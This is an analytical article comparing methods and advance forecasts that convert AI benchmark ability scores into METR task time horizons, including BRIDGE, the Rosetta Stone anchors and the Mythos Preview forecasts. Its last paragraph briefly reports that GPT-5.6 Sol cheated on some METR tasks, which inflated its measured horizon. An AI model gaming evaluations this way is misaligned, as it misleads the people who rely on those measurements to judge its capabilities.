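| Sigmoid | 3 | 0.970 | 26% | 11.8 |
| Two lines meeting at 130 | 4 | 0.972 | 18% | 16.8 |
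| Quadratic | 3 | 0.959 | 32% | 27.1 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.978 | 23% | 7.7 |

The longest prediction is 3.5 times the shortest, although Mythos scores less than ten points above Opus 4.6 on a scale where the data span 92. The cubic has the best R-squared but the least believable forecast. It bends down after the last few data points, so its prediction for Mythos is shorter than the horizon METR had measured for Opus 4.6, the less able model. The power law and the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, also put Mythos below 12 hours. The quadratic instead predicts too long a horizon, because the old models' horizons hardly differ from one another and the fitted curve therefore starts flat and then climbs steeply.

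R-squared doesn't help in choosing among these, because a curve with an extra parameter can always fit the points at least as closely. Leave-one-out error is better, but it would favour the power law. A power law raises the score to a fixed power, so its predictions depend on where the scale has its zero, which is arbitrary. Moving the zero doesn't affect the straight line's predictions, because the intercept absorbs the shift.

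Fitting only the 14 newer models removes much of the disagreement between the line and the quadratic, which then give 16.4 and 16.1 hours. This is some reassurance about predictions near the data, but the agreement depends on leaving out the models that made the curves differ.

The shape of the fitted curve matters more at 80% success than at 50%. Donahue fitted lines and quadratics to three selections of the models, and the resulting predictions for Mythos's 80% horizon ran from 0.9 to 4.3 hours, nearly a fivefold range. The predictions for its 50% horizon differed by less than a factor of two. METR added an early version of Mythos to its chart in May 2026, and a later section compares the result with Donahue's and other forecasts.

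### Why the fits look so good

An R-squared of 0.946 sounds close to perfect, but it measures the errors relative to how widely the outcomes are spread:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the log horizons}}$$

Donahue's horizons run from 4 minutes to 12 hours, about seven and a half doublings, with a standard deviation of 2.4 doublings. An R-squared of 0.946 leaves 5.4% of the variance unexplained. The typical error is therefore $2.4 \times \sqrt{0.054} \approx 0.56$ doublings, so predictions are typically off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If the errors stayed the same size but the horizons had a standard deviation of only one doubling, the R-squared would be 0.69.

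A wide range of horizons makes R-squared high even when individual predictions are rough. The factor of 1.5 is the relevant number for someone who already knows that a new model is near the frontier and wants to know whether its horizon is six hours or nine.

The error also varies between models. The 19-model line does worst on GPT-4, predicting 1.3 minutes against a measured 4. GPT-4 scores 24 points below GPT-4 Turbo on Donahue's scale, but METR gives them the same horizon. Without the five oldest models, the typical error shrinks to a factor of about 1.2. The R-squared rises only from 0.946 to 0.977, because the range of horizons also shrinks.

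### Ability against release date

Kwa and colleagues got an R-squared of at least 0.96 predicting time horizons from release date alone, higher than the 0.85 Ho and colleagues got from ability. The comparison is unfair to ability because Kwa and colleagues scored their line on the same models they had fitted it to, while Ho and colleagues tested on held-out models. Kwa and colleagues' data also covered a much wider range. Their 12 frontier models had horizons from two seconds to 110 minutes, nearly 12 doublings, whereas Ho and colleagues' scores start in 2023.

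Donahue's table allows a fairer comparison because it gives a score, a horizon and a release date for each of 19 models. A straight line predicting horizon has an R-squared of 0.93 when fitted on release date and 0.946 when fitted on ability. That small advantage for ability means little, because ability scores follow release date so closely (R-squared of 0.98) that 19 models are too few to tell which predictor matters.

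The 14 newer models are more informative. For these models, release date alone gives an R-squared of 0.94, compared with 0.977 for ability alone. Adding ability to a regression on release date explains more than 60% of the remaining variation, while adding release date to a regression on ability explains almost nothing more.

Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out two days apart in August 2025, so a rule based on release date predicts almost the same horizon for both. Their ability scores are 150.8 and 162.2, which the 14-model line converts to 103 and 211 minutes. METR measured 100 and 203 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026, with scores of 177.0 and 173.8. The line predicts 9.0 and 7.3 hours, and METR measured 12.0 and 5.8 hours. The predictions put both pairs in the right order, but in the second pair they differ by only 1.7 hours, compared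 with a measured gap of 6.2 hours.

A single straight line may understate how well release date predicts time horizons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of trend in METR's log horizons since 2023, judging each by how well it predicted later releases. The best used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for the rest. The reasoning models' line starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. This kind of trend also fit the ECI best. A release-date rule with two lines would compare better with ability as a predictor over the full period, but it would gain less among the 14 newer models, most of which are reasoning models.

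The regressions so far provide the least evidence about models whose ability is most unusual for their release date. METR mainly measures models near the frontier, and none of Donahue's 19 models is a small, cheap one like GPT-5 mini.

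## Anchoring the scale to individual tasks with known human times

A regression over models can use only the couple of dozen models that METR has measured, but individual tasks supply many more data points. METR has a human time for each of its tasks. If each task also had a difficulty on the same scale as the models' abilities, researchers could fit a line from difficulty to human time and use it to predict a horizon for any model with an ability on that scale, including models METR hasn't tested. Liu and colleagues built such a conversion, called BRIDGE (Benchmark Response Inferred Difficulty Grounded in Elapsed human time).

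### From passes and failures to hours

BRIDGE starts from a table with a row for each task and a column for each AI system. Each cell is 1 if the system completed the task, 0 if it failed, and blank if there is no result. The tasks are METR's original 170 and tasks from four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (professional work from 44 occupations) and Cybench (hacking challenges). About half the cells are filled.

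METR ran each model several times on each task, but each cell has room for only one result, so Liu and colleagues entered a 1 if the model succeeded on at least half of its runs. They then fitted the two-parameter IRT formula to the whole table at once:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

This has the same form as the formula behind the ECI, with $\theta_j$ as the ability of system $j$. But the difficulty $b_i$ and the slope $a_i$, called the discrimination, belong to a single task instead of a whole benchmark.

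Suppose four models have abilities of −2, −1, 0 and 1. If only the two strongest complete a task, its difficulty is probably between −1 and 0. If only the strongest completes it, the difficulty is probably between 0 and 1. These estimates don't use human times or task descriptions.

The human times come in at the next step. For METR's tasks, Liu and colleagues regressed the logarithm of human time on difficulty:

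$$\log h_i = \text{slope} \times b_i + \text{intercept}$$

The line has an R-squared of 0.81. Human time increases by a factor of 2.26 with each unit of difficulty, so it doubles about every 0.85 units. Substituting a model's ability $\theta_j$ for the task difficulty $b_i$ gives the model's 50% horizon. If one model's ability is 1.7 units above another's, its predicted horizon is four times as long.

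BRIDGE does not use METR's reported horizons in this calculation, so its predictions are not fitted to METR's figures. Any constant gap between the two methods therefore remains in the predictions, whereas a regression over models would remove it.

Errors on single tasks can also be large despite an R-squared of 0.81, because METR's tasks range from about a second to 30 hours. If their times were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the typical error would be a factor of about four. Such errors partly cancel when one line is fitted to 170 tasks, but not when BRIDGE estimates the length of one new task. Some of the scatter must come from the human times. As a commenter on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out, the public data have only one time per task, which isn't enough to estimate how far off each time might be.

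### Predicted times on other benchmarks

Two of the other benchmarks have human times that can be used to check the predictions. For SWE-bench Verified, annotators sorted the 500 tasks into four time ranges: 194 under 15 minutes, 261 between 15 minutes and an hour, 42 between one and four hours, and 3 above four hours. BRIDGE's median prediction rises from each range to the next, and 41.6% of its predictions fall in the right range. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to estimate the times from the task descriptions, it got 6.6% right.

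That is a low bar, because someone who answered "15 minutes to an hour" for every task would get 52% right. BRIDGE does contain information that this constant guess lacks. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But it was right on only 18% of the tasks in the largest range. Its predictions cluster between 4 and 15 minutes, so most of those misses were probably too short.

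The Cybench results look much better. Liu and colleagues compared predictions with first-solve times, which measure how long the fastest team took to solve each challenge in the original competition. They also tested a simple baseline that replaces IRT with each task's raw success rate.

| Method | R-squared | Within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|
| Raw success rate | −1.37 | 2 of 13 |
| GPT-5.2's estimates | −0.60 | 1 of 13 |
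| Gemini 3 Pro's estimates | 0.19 | 5 of 13 |
| BRIDGE | 0.45 | 12 of 13 |

The raw success rate does badly because it doesn't account for which models attempted a task. A hard task that only strong models tried can have the same success rate as an easy task that weak models tried. IRT corrects for this, which is the clearest benefit of its added complexity.

The headline figure of 92.3% within a factor of two represents 12 of 13 tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 64% to nearly 100%. Predicting within a factor of two is also easy when the tasks are of similar length. If all 13 had taken between half an hour and two hours, guessing one hour every time would have scored 100%. Guessing the same time for every task would not raise R-squared, and the reported R-squared of 0.45 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

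Liu and colleagues reasonably left out the Cybench tasks that no model solved, because the data can't determine how difficult those tasks are. If every model fails a task, a difficulty of 10 fits the results as well as a difficulty of 5. But the result then covers only tasks that at least one tested model could solve, and people most want time estimates for harder tasks.

First-solve times also measure something different from METR's times, which come from people new to the task. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, used first-solve times as a proxy for human working time, then agreed with a reader who objected that they represent the fastest time in a group, not a typical expert's. Predictions calibrated on METR's times should mostly be longer than the fastest team's time, so a close match may mean that BRIDGE's estimates are too short by METR's standard.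 However, first-solve times can include time spent on other things, because competing teams may work on several challenges at once or one after another while the clock keeps running.

MLE-bench and GDPval offer weaker checks. Liu and colleagues turned each MLE-bench competition into three tasks: making a valid submission, beating the median entrant and winning a medal. BRIDGE estimates much shorter times for valid submissions than for the other two, and its estimates for medals are mostly 4 to 64 hours. This order follows almost automatically from the data, since a system can't win a medal without a valid submission. For GDPval, the most common estimates are 4 to 15 minutes, which seems short for professional work. Gemini 3 Pro graded the attempts, including its own, without seeing experts' answers. Lenient grading would make tasks look easier and therefore shorter.

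### A frontier horizon of two hours

To trace progress, Liu and colleagues took the most able model from each two-month period and converted its ability into a 50% time horizon. This horizon doubles about every six months and reaches roughly two hours with Claude Opus 4.5. METR had estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for the same model, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Two hours is just inside that interval, but METR's central estimate is more than twice as long.

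The direction of the regression could explain much of this gap. BRIDGE estimates the average log time of tasks at a given difficulty, while METR's horizon depends on the difficulty of tasks at a given length. The two regression lines would be identical if difficulty and length were perfectly correlated. Otherwise, the tasks that are hardest for models are hard partly for reasons other than length, so their average length is less extreme than their difficulty. Reading horizons off BRIDGE's line therefore makes strong models' horizons too short and weak models' too long.

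The R-squared is 0.81, so fitting difficulty on log time and then inverting the line makes it steeper by a factor of $1/0.81$, or 1.23. One unit of ability then multiplies the horizon by 2.74 instead of 2.26. If the geometric mean of the human times for METR's tasks is five minutes, a two-hour horizon is 24 times the mean, and $24^{1.23}$ is about 50, so the corrected horizon is a little over four hours. With a mean of ten minutes, it would be about 3.6 hours. The same correction shortens the doubling time from six months to just under five. These figures are rough, but they suggest that BRIDGE's difficulties agree with METR's measurements better than BRIDGE's published horizons do.

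At 80% success, BRIDGE gives the longer horizon instead. Its frontier horizon is about 40 minutes, a third of its 50% horizon, while METR measured 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, less than a tenth of that model's 50% horizon. An 80% horizon depends on the tasks' discriminations as well as their difficulties, so Liu and colleagues average predicted success over groups of 15 neighbouring tasks and find where the average crosses 80%.

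Reducing METR's runs to a single pass or fail affects this calculation. A model that succeeds on 70% of its runs has a 94% chance of passing at least four of eight, while one that succeeds on 30% has a 19% chance. The rule exaggerates differences in reliability and makes success appear to fall more steeply as tasks get harder. An 80% chance of passing a METR task then corresponds to success on only about 58% of individual runs. The rule may also partly explain why METR's tasks have the highest average discrimination of the four benchmarks for which Liu and colleagues report it (3.92, compared with 1.80 for SWE-bench Verified).

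### Few links to the newest models

The fit includes METR results for 14 models, the newest being Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Only six of those 14 also have SWE-bench results under the same name, and only one, GPT-4o, has Cybench results. None has results on MLE-bench or GDPval. BRIDGE can therefore connect those two benchmarks to human time only through models that also have SWE-bench or Cybench results.

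Claude Opus 4.5 has results only on SWE-bench, where annotators estimated that 91% of the tasks take under an hour. Its two-hour horizon therefore depends on its SWE-bench ability and on six older models to relate SWE-bench to METR's tasks. If newer models have improved by different amounts on the two sets of tasks, BRIDGE can't detect it.

Liu and colleagues found their estimates stable when they removed up to 70% of the entries in the table. This suggests that the method doesn't need all of that data, but resampling can't make up for the lack of recent models' results on METR tasks.

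The links may also explain a disagreement about which model was best. BRIDGE ranks Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch AI's ability scores put Gemini 3 Pro first. Liu and colleagues suspect that the choice of benchmarks caused the difference. In their data, Gemini 3 Pro's ability estimate comes from four benchmarks, while Claude Opus 4.5's comes only from a coding test. A ranking of general ability and a ranking of ability at software tasks can differ and both be right, but converting them gives different time horizons.

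The six-month doubling time also depends on METR's data. Liu and colleagues describe it as independent validation that didn't require human time annotations. They needed no new annotations, but the conversion to hours relies entirely on METR's timings, and the only results for several of the older models come from METR's runs. The new evidence comes mainly from the models of 2025. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, possibly shorter since 2024. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which also fits an IRT model to individual tasks but uses only METR's TH1.1 data, estimates 4.3 months under steady exponential growth, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. BRIDGE confirms that horizons have grown exponentially, but the rate remains uncertain.

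Despite these problems, anchoring by task has an advantage over regressions across models. Someone could run a few recent models on METR's public tasks and add the results to the table, which would improve the weakest part of the method without timing any more people. But the method needs results for individual tasks, so it can't use as wide a range of tests as the ECI does.

### Human groups as reference points

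*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, March 2026) anchors Ho and colleagues' ability scale to groups of people instead of human working time. The lab collected human scores from the literature, entered each group in the data as if it were another AI model, and estimated its ability with the usual fit. The dates in the table are when the trend in leading models' ability crosses each group's level.

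| Group | Ability | Human scores used | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 35%, ScienceQA 88% | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 22%, GSM8K 97%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72% | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 81% and 70%, MMLU 90% | May 2025 |
| Committee of experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 80% | – |
| Top performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH 90% | October 2027 (projected) |

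Gemini 2.5 Pro has the same ability as the domain experts, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scores 2.81. (It scored 2.65 in Ho and colleagues' fit, but the lab changed the set of benchmarks and the zero of the scale.)

This orderly ranking depends on leaving out eight of the 38 benchmarks, such as ARC-AGI and the commonsense test HellaSwag, which are easy for people and were hard for AI. With all 38 included, the average human ranks above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts. Researchers have mostly tested ordinary people on commonsense questions and experts on difficult science. Because the scale measures how hard tasks are for AI, a crowd worker who does well at visual puzzles gets a very high ability score. The lab attributes the odd ranking to missing data and to the assumption that a single ability underlies every test.

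Most groups have only two to four scores. The top performers' position depends on one expert player's score on GeoBench and one mathematics medallist's score on MATH. The published interval for the 2027 crossing (May 2027 to March 2028) leaves out the uncertainty in that position. The labels are also debatable, since the lab later moved the same medallist from "top performer" to "domain expert" and the 90% MMLU score from "domain expert" to "high school top performer".

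One reader objected to the labels more broadly, arguing that average people, skilled generalists and experts are all still employable, so in an important sense AI hasn't passed them. The reader thought the labels obscured a simpler finding, that AI can do increasingly complex tasks, which METR's work had already made obvious. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab replied that real experts had taken these tests under time limits and scored below the leading models, but agreed that this doesn't mean the models can replace them at work. The lab was defending the comparison of test scores, but readers may still take a label such as "domain expert" to refer to a job.

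Combining the two anchors gives absurd results. Ho and colleagues' formula would convert the average human's score of 0.55 to a time horizon of about five seconds and the top performer's 4.53 to about 3,100 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work. The change of scale makes these numbers inexact, but no plausible adjustment would make them realistic. The formula describes how AI models' test scores relate to their performance on long software tasks, and that relationship does not carry over to people, who can score 35% on MMLU and still work on one task all afternoon.

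A follow-up from the same lab, *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), replaces the single ability with four: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks that require a series of actions), and performance on older question-answering tests. It predicts left-out scores much better than the single-ability version. Leading models are above every human group on science, which the lab attributes more to breadth of recall than to skill at research. On fluid intelligence, they have probably passed the average human but not the experts. On agentic capabilities, they were reaching the level of the skilled generalists in August 2026.

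The agentic comparison is the closest of the four to a time horizon, but its human data are sparse. The lab's list has no human scores for GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index or SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmarks that define this ability most clearly. Test results fill only 6% of the possible cells, so the lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists on every ability. Even then, four of its ten runs converged on a different solution that fits the scores equally well. In that solution, the human groups rank much lower on agentic capabilities, and AI will soon pass all of them.

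## Forecasts made before METR's measurements, and how they fared

A forecaster who already knows the horizons can try different curves, benchmarks and groups of models and keep whatever fits best. Publishing a prediction before METR releases its result prevents this, so advance forecasts are the strictest test of a conversion.

Epoch AI published forecasts for three models in December 2025. In February 2026 another forecaster predicted the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex with a weighted regression, which Donahue cites as related work. In April, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* and Donahue each gave a predicted horizon for Claude Mythos Preview.

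The table compares these forecasts with METR's TH1.1 values, as corrected in March 2026. The ratio is the forecast divided by METR's value, so 0.5 means the forecast was half the measured horizon. METR gave only a minimum for Mythos's 50% horizon, so those ratios are upper limits.

| Forecast | Model and success rate | Predicted (hours) | METR (hours) | Ratio | METR published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
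| Epoch AI, December 2025: ECI regression | Gemini 3 Pro, 50% | 4.9 | 3.7 | 1.31 | February 3 |
| | GPT-5.2, 50% | 3.5 | 5.9 | 0.60 | February 4 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5, 50% | 2.6 | 4.9 | 0.53 | December 19 |
| February 2026: weighted regression, adjusted by judgement | Claude Opus 4.6, 50% | 8.7 | 12.0 | 0.73 | February 20 |
| | GPT-5.3 Codex, 50% | 8.25 | 5.8 | 1.42 | February 20 |
| Donahue, April 7: self-reported scores | Mythos Preview, 50% | 16 | at least 16 | at most 1.0 | May 8 |
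| | Mythos Preview, 80% | 2.7 | 3.1 | 0.87 | May 8 |
| *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, April: AECI regression | Mythos Preview, 50% | 40.3 | at least 16 | at most 2.5 | May 8 |
| | Mythos Preview, 80% | 5.5 | 3.1 | 1.77 | May 8 |
| *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, April: AECI trend | Mythos Preview, 50% | 87 | at least 16 | at most 5.4 | May 8 |

Seven of the forecasts can be compared with a definite METR value. All seven are within a factor of two of it, and the typical error is a factor of 1.5. That is much worse than the median errors of 22% and 9% that Donahue found by leaving out one model at a time. Errors of this size can also easily put rival models in the wrong order, since the longest horizon among Epoch AI's three models was only 1.6 times the shortest.

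### Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5

The December forecasts come from a chart by Epoch AI, which Mordi reported in a short news item. Epoch AI had fitted METR's horizons to the ECI with an R-squared of 0.92 and applied the fit to Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, so the forecasts are no older than that. METR published its result for Opus 4.5 on December 19, very probably after the forecast. It published the other two results in February, so nobody outside METR could have known them in December.

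Epoch AI predicted the longest time horizon for Gemini 3 Pro, which turned out to have the shortest of the three models when METR measured them. The forecasts were also 25% too low on average. If Epoch AI had predicted 3.5 hours for all three models, the typical error would have been a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.6. So the forecasts were roughly right for the new models as a group, but the predicted differences between the models made them less accurate.

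A forecast made without benchmarks would also have been more accurate. Extending GPT-5's original time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues had found gives 3.2 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.3 for Opus 4.5 and 3.4 for GPT-5.2, with a typical error of 1.4. A four-month doubling time would have been more accurate still, but choosing it now relies on hindsight.

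The problem was mostly in the ability scores. The forecasts for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 differ by 0.9 doublings, which is four or five ECI points at the usual slope. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a later page with more benchmark results, puts the two models one point apart, at 153 and 152, and GPT-5.2 above both at 155. The scores were not precise enough to rank the models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At five points per doubling, the horizon at the top of that interval is 2.6 times the horizon at the bottom, a wider spread than the 1.9-fold difference between Epoch AI's longest and shortest forecasts.

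The later scores would have produced better predictions. If we start from GPT-5's 150 points and 3.4 hours on TH1.1, and double the time horizon for every five points, we get 6.8 hours for GPT-5.2, 5.1 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.5 for Opus 4.5. The typical error falls to a factor of 1.2, and GPT-5.2 moves to the top, although Gemini 3 Pro is still wrongly ahead of Opus 4.5. Nobody could have made this forecast in December, because the scores and the TH1.1 value for GPT-5 came later. But the improvement suggests that the early scores caused more of the original error than the conversion did.

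METR's figures are also uncertain. The forecasts for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are inside METR's 95% intervals. The forecast for Opus 4.5 is just below the TH1.1 interval, which starts at 2.7 hours, but well inside the wider interval from the original suite. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* noticed that the model had succeeded on a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to sixteen. The shorter tasks alone would have suggested a horizon below Epoch AI's forecast of 2.6 hours, but the longer ones raised METR's estimate to almost five hours.

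### Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex

Anthropic and OpenAI released these two models on February 5, 2026, and METR published both horizons on February 20. The February forecaster made the forecast between those dates. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the ECI, kept ten that test difficult reasoning or long tasks, and used a regression to relate the resulting scores to the horizons of eight models from 2025. The forecaster assumed a new model would most resemble the stronger models, so the regression gave them more weight, with the strongest weighted twice as heavily as the weakest.

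Both new models had only three or four usable benchmark results. The only test they shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, which sets tasks at a computer's command line. Codex scored 65% on it and Opus 63%. The regression still predicted a much longer horizon for Opus, largely because Opus scored very high on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles. The forecaster's Twitter followers guessed an average of 8.7 hours for Codex, which was roughly the regression's prediction, and 7.9 hours for Opus.

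The forecaster distrusted the large gap that the regression predicted between Opus and Codex, because developers tend to publish results that flatter their models and Anthropic had not reported a score on SWE-Bench Pro, a hard coding test. The final forecast was therefore a personal guess of about 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex. METR then measured 12.0 and 5.8 hours. The regression had correctly put Opus well ahead, and the forecaster's adjustment removed most of that lead.

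Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro shortly after the forecast appeared, and adding its benchmark results moved Codex slightly ahead of Opus, reversing their order. Because Gemini 3.1 Pro did extremely well on ARC-AGI-2, the refit lowered that benchmark's estimated difficulty, which made Opus's high score there less impressive. The refit also raised the estimated difficulty of SWE-Bench Pro, which helped Codex. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the longest predicted time horizon of the three, at 11 hours.

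Neither Opus nor Codex had taken a new test. Each model had so few results that a revised estimate of one benchmark's difficulty was enough to change which of them ranked higher, and the additional data made the ranking worse. The refit appeared on February 20, the same day as METR's results, so it may not have been an advance forecast.

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours (Aigazine, *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record*). Two weeks later, in March, METR corrected this to 12.0 hours. The forecast of 8.7 hours was 40% below the first estimate and 27% below the corrected one. The corrected interval is still wide, from 5 to 66 hours, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who stressed how noisy the measurement was. The forecasts for both models are inside METR's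 intervals.

Other forecasting methods also had trouble with this jump. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher looked back at predictions for 2026 made on January 14, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Weeks later, the researcher considered the software engineering forecasts much too conservative.

Extrapolating from the jump carried the opposite risk. In *AGI Progress Journal*, Akimov calculated a doubling time of 49 days from METR's uncorrected values of 394 minutes for GPT-5.2 and 870 minutes for Opus 4.6. Akimov's accelerating trend had a slower current doubling time of 77 days and reached a time horizon of 60 hours in July 2026.

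### Claude Mythos Preview at 50% success

The forecasts for Mythos Preview range from 16 to 87 hours. METR tested an early version of the model in March, before any of the forecasts appeared, but published no results until May 8, so the forecasters didn't have them.

METR then reported a 50% horizon of "at least 16hrs", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It declined to give a more exact figure because its suite has too few tasks that long. The interval excludes the 87-hour forecast but includes both Donahue's 16 hours and the AECI regression's 40.3 hours, so it doesn't show which was closer. Donahue's figure equals METR's minimum, so it could be about right or much too low.

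The result is more useful for judging Donahue's alternative fits. The cubic curve and GPQA Diamond alone gave predictions below METR's interval. The power law and the sigmoid gave predictions inside the interval but below the 16-hour minimum. Donahue wrote that the various methods clustered around 10 to 17 hours, and most of that range now looks too low. The curves that flattened or bent downwards at the top of the scale did worst, and the straight line did better.

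### Where the 87 hours came from

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* bases its estimate on how fast Anthropic's ability scores were rising. Anthropic had fitted its AECI scores with a line that changes slope at a chosen model. With the change at Opus 4.6, the score rises by 15.7 points a year before it and 67.4 points a year after it, or 4.28 times as fast. The article assumes that time horizons had been doubling every three months and would speed up by the same factor, which gives a doubling time of 0.7 months. The two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos then contain 2.86 doublings:

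$$12 \times 2^{2.86} \approx 87\ \text{hours}$$

This calculation leaves out the most direct evidence, the difference between the two models' scores. The article estimates from Anthropic's chart that the difference is about eight points, or seven on a later version of the chart. Under the article's assumptions, the four doublings in a year correspond to 15.7 points, or 3.9 points per doubling. Eight points are then about two doublings, which gives a time horizon of 49 hours, and seven points give 41 hours. At the five points per doubling that Epoch AI mentioned for the public index, eight points give 36 hours, though a point on Anthropic's index may not equal a point on the public one.

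Mythos would have to score about 11 points above Opus 4.6 to get 2.86 doublings. The article's author noticed part of this discrepancy and wondered whether the chart reading was wrong, because an eight-point gain is about six months of progress at the old rate, whereas the faster slope implied 8.6 months.

Another possibility is that Anthropic's steeper line starts from the earlier trend's value on the day Opus 4.6 was released. If Opus 4.6 was already three points above that value, Mythos could be 11 points above it but only eight above Opus 4.6. Applying 11 points' worth of doublings to Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon would then count those three points twice.

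*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* avoids this problem because it relates scores to horizons without using a growth rate. Its prediction of 40.3 hours is close to what the score difference gives under either slope. Most of the 87-hour forecast's excess came from the growth rate, so that forecast is weak evidence against converting ability scores to horizons.

### The 80% result and the version METR tested

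METR measured Mythos's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. This measurement was more reliable because it was well within the range of the task suite. Donahue's forecast was 13% too low. The AECI forecast was 77% too high, even though the AECI regression for 50% horizons had an R-squared above 0.99. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gave no figure for the 80% horizon.

Donahue's success depended on the choice of curve. A quadratic fitted to the same 14 models predicted 1.4 hours, less than half the measured value, and Donahue advised readers to treat the 2.7 hours as a rough indication. A forecast from release dates would have done nearly as well. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 38 minutes, and doubling that every four months until Mythos's announcement on April 7 gives about 2.5 hours. Using the older doubling time of seven months gives 1.4 hours. The Mythos result therefore doesn't show that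 ability scores predict better than dates, although Donahue's forecast had the advantage of not assuming a growth rate.

*Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* objects to scoring its forecast against METR's result, because METR tested a version from February or March, while Anthropic's AECI score was for the version it launched on April 7. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found a substantial gap between the early and launch versions on some of its cybersecurity tests, and the paper calls a similar gap in software engineering plausible.

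This objection is reasonable, but it holds only if the two versions differed greatly in ability. The AECI regression predicted 80% horizons of 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.5 hours for the launch version of Mythos. METR measured 3.1 hours, which on a logarithmic scale is only about a quarter of the way from the lower prediction to the higher one. If the regression was right, the early version was much closer to Opus 4.7 than to the model Anthropic announced weeks later. This is possible if the model improved a lot late in training, but the cybersecurity results don't show how large the gap was on METR's tasks.

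The objection would also cast doubt on the apparent accuracy of Donahue's forecast, which used benchmark scores for the launch version too. If that version has an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours, Donahue's forecast of 2.7 hours was about half the correct value. If the two versions are about equally good at METR's tasks, Donahue's forecast was close and the AECI forecast was far too high. METR would have to test the launch version to determine which is true.

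### The AECI refit

The AECI forecasts changed when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic calculated the new model's score from 11 evaluations, down from 25 for earlier launches. All the scores on Anthropic's new chart had shifted slightly, so the forecaster refitted the regression, inferring that Anthropic had recalculated every model's score on the smaller set.

| Model | 50% horizon, first fit (hours) | 50%, refit | 80%, first fit | 80%, refit |
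|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 | 15.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 20.0 | – | 2.8 |
| Mythos Preview (launch version) | 40.3 | 33.8 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

The predictions for Opus 4.7 and Mythos fell by 15% to 18%, although the models had not changed. Part of the drop could come from reading the scores off a chart, since Anthropic doesn't publish them as numbers. As with the February forecast, a change in the benchmark data moved the predicted horizons.

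The refit came after METR published its result for the early version of Mythos, so the refitted figures can't count as forecasts of that result. The revised 80% prediction of 4.6 hours is still 48% above METR's 3.1 hours. On the refitted line, the early version would be only slightly ahead of Opus 4.8.

### Predictions still waiting for a result

In early September 2026, METR's tracker had no horizon newer than the one for Mythos, so the forecasts for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and the launch version of Mythos could not be compared with TH1.1 results. The 80% forecasts of 2.2, 2.8 and 4.6 hours would be the easiest to check, because all three are within the range that METR's suite can measure.

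Donahue also made a forecast for Muse Spark, which Meta released on April 8. Its ability score of 167.7 is almost the same as Opus 4.5's 167.6, so the regression predicts a horizon of about five hours. Muse Spark reached its score differently from Opus 4.5, doing particularly well on tests involving images and health questions. It is weaker than Opus 4.6 on the coding and computer tasks closest to METR's.

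Measuring Muse Spark's time horizon would show whether models with the same overall score but different strengths have the same horizon. The predicted horizon is also short enough for METR to measure well. But the test would need a stricter standard than Donahue's, under which either Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours or Gemini 3 Pro's 3.7 hours would match the forecast.

METR published figures for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on June 26, but they vary too much with the scoring of cheating to settle a forecast. The model cheated on some tasks, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists three values for its 50% horizon: about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of them robust. Donahue had warned that such cheating could inflate a measured horizon for Mythos.

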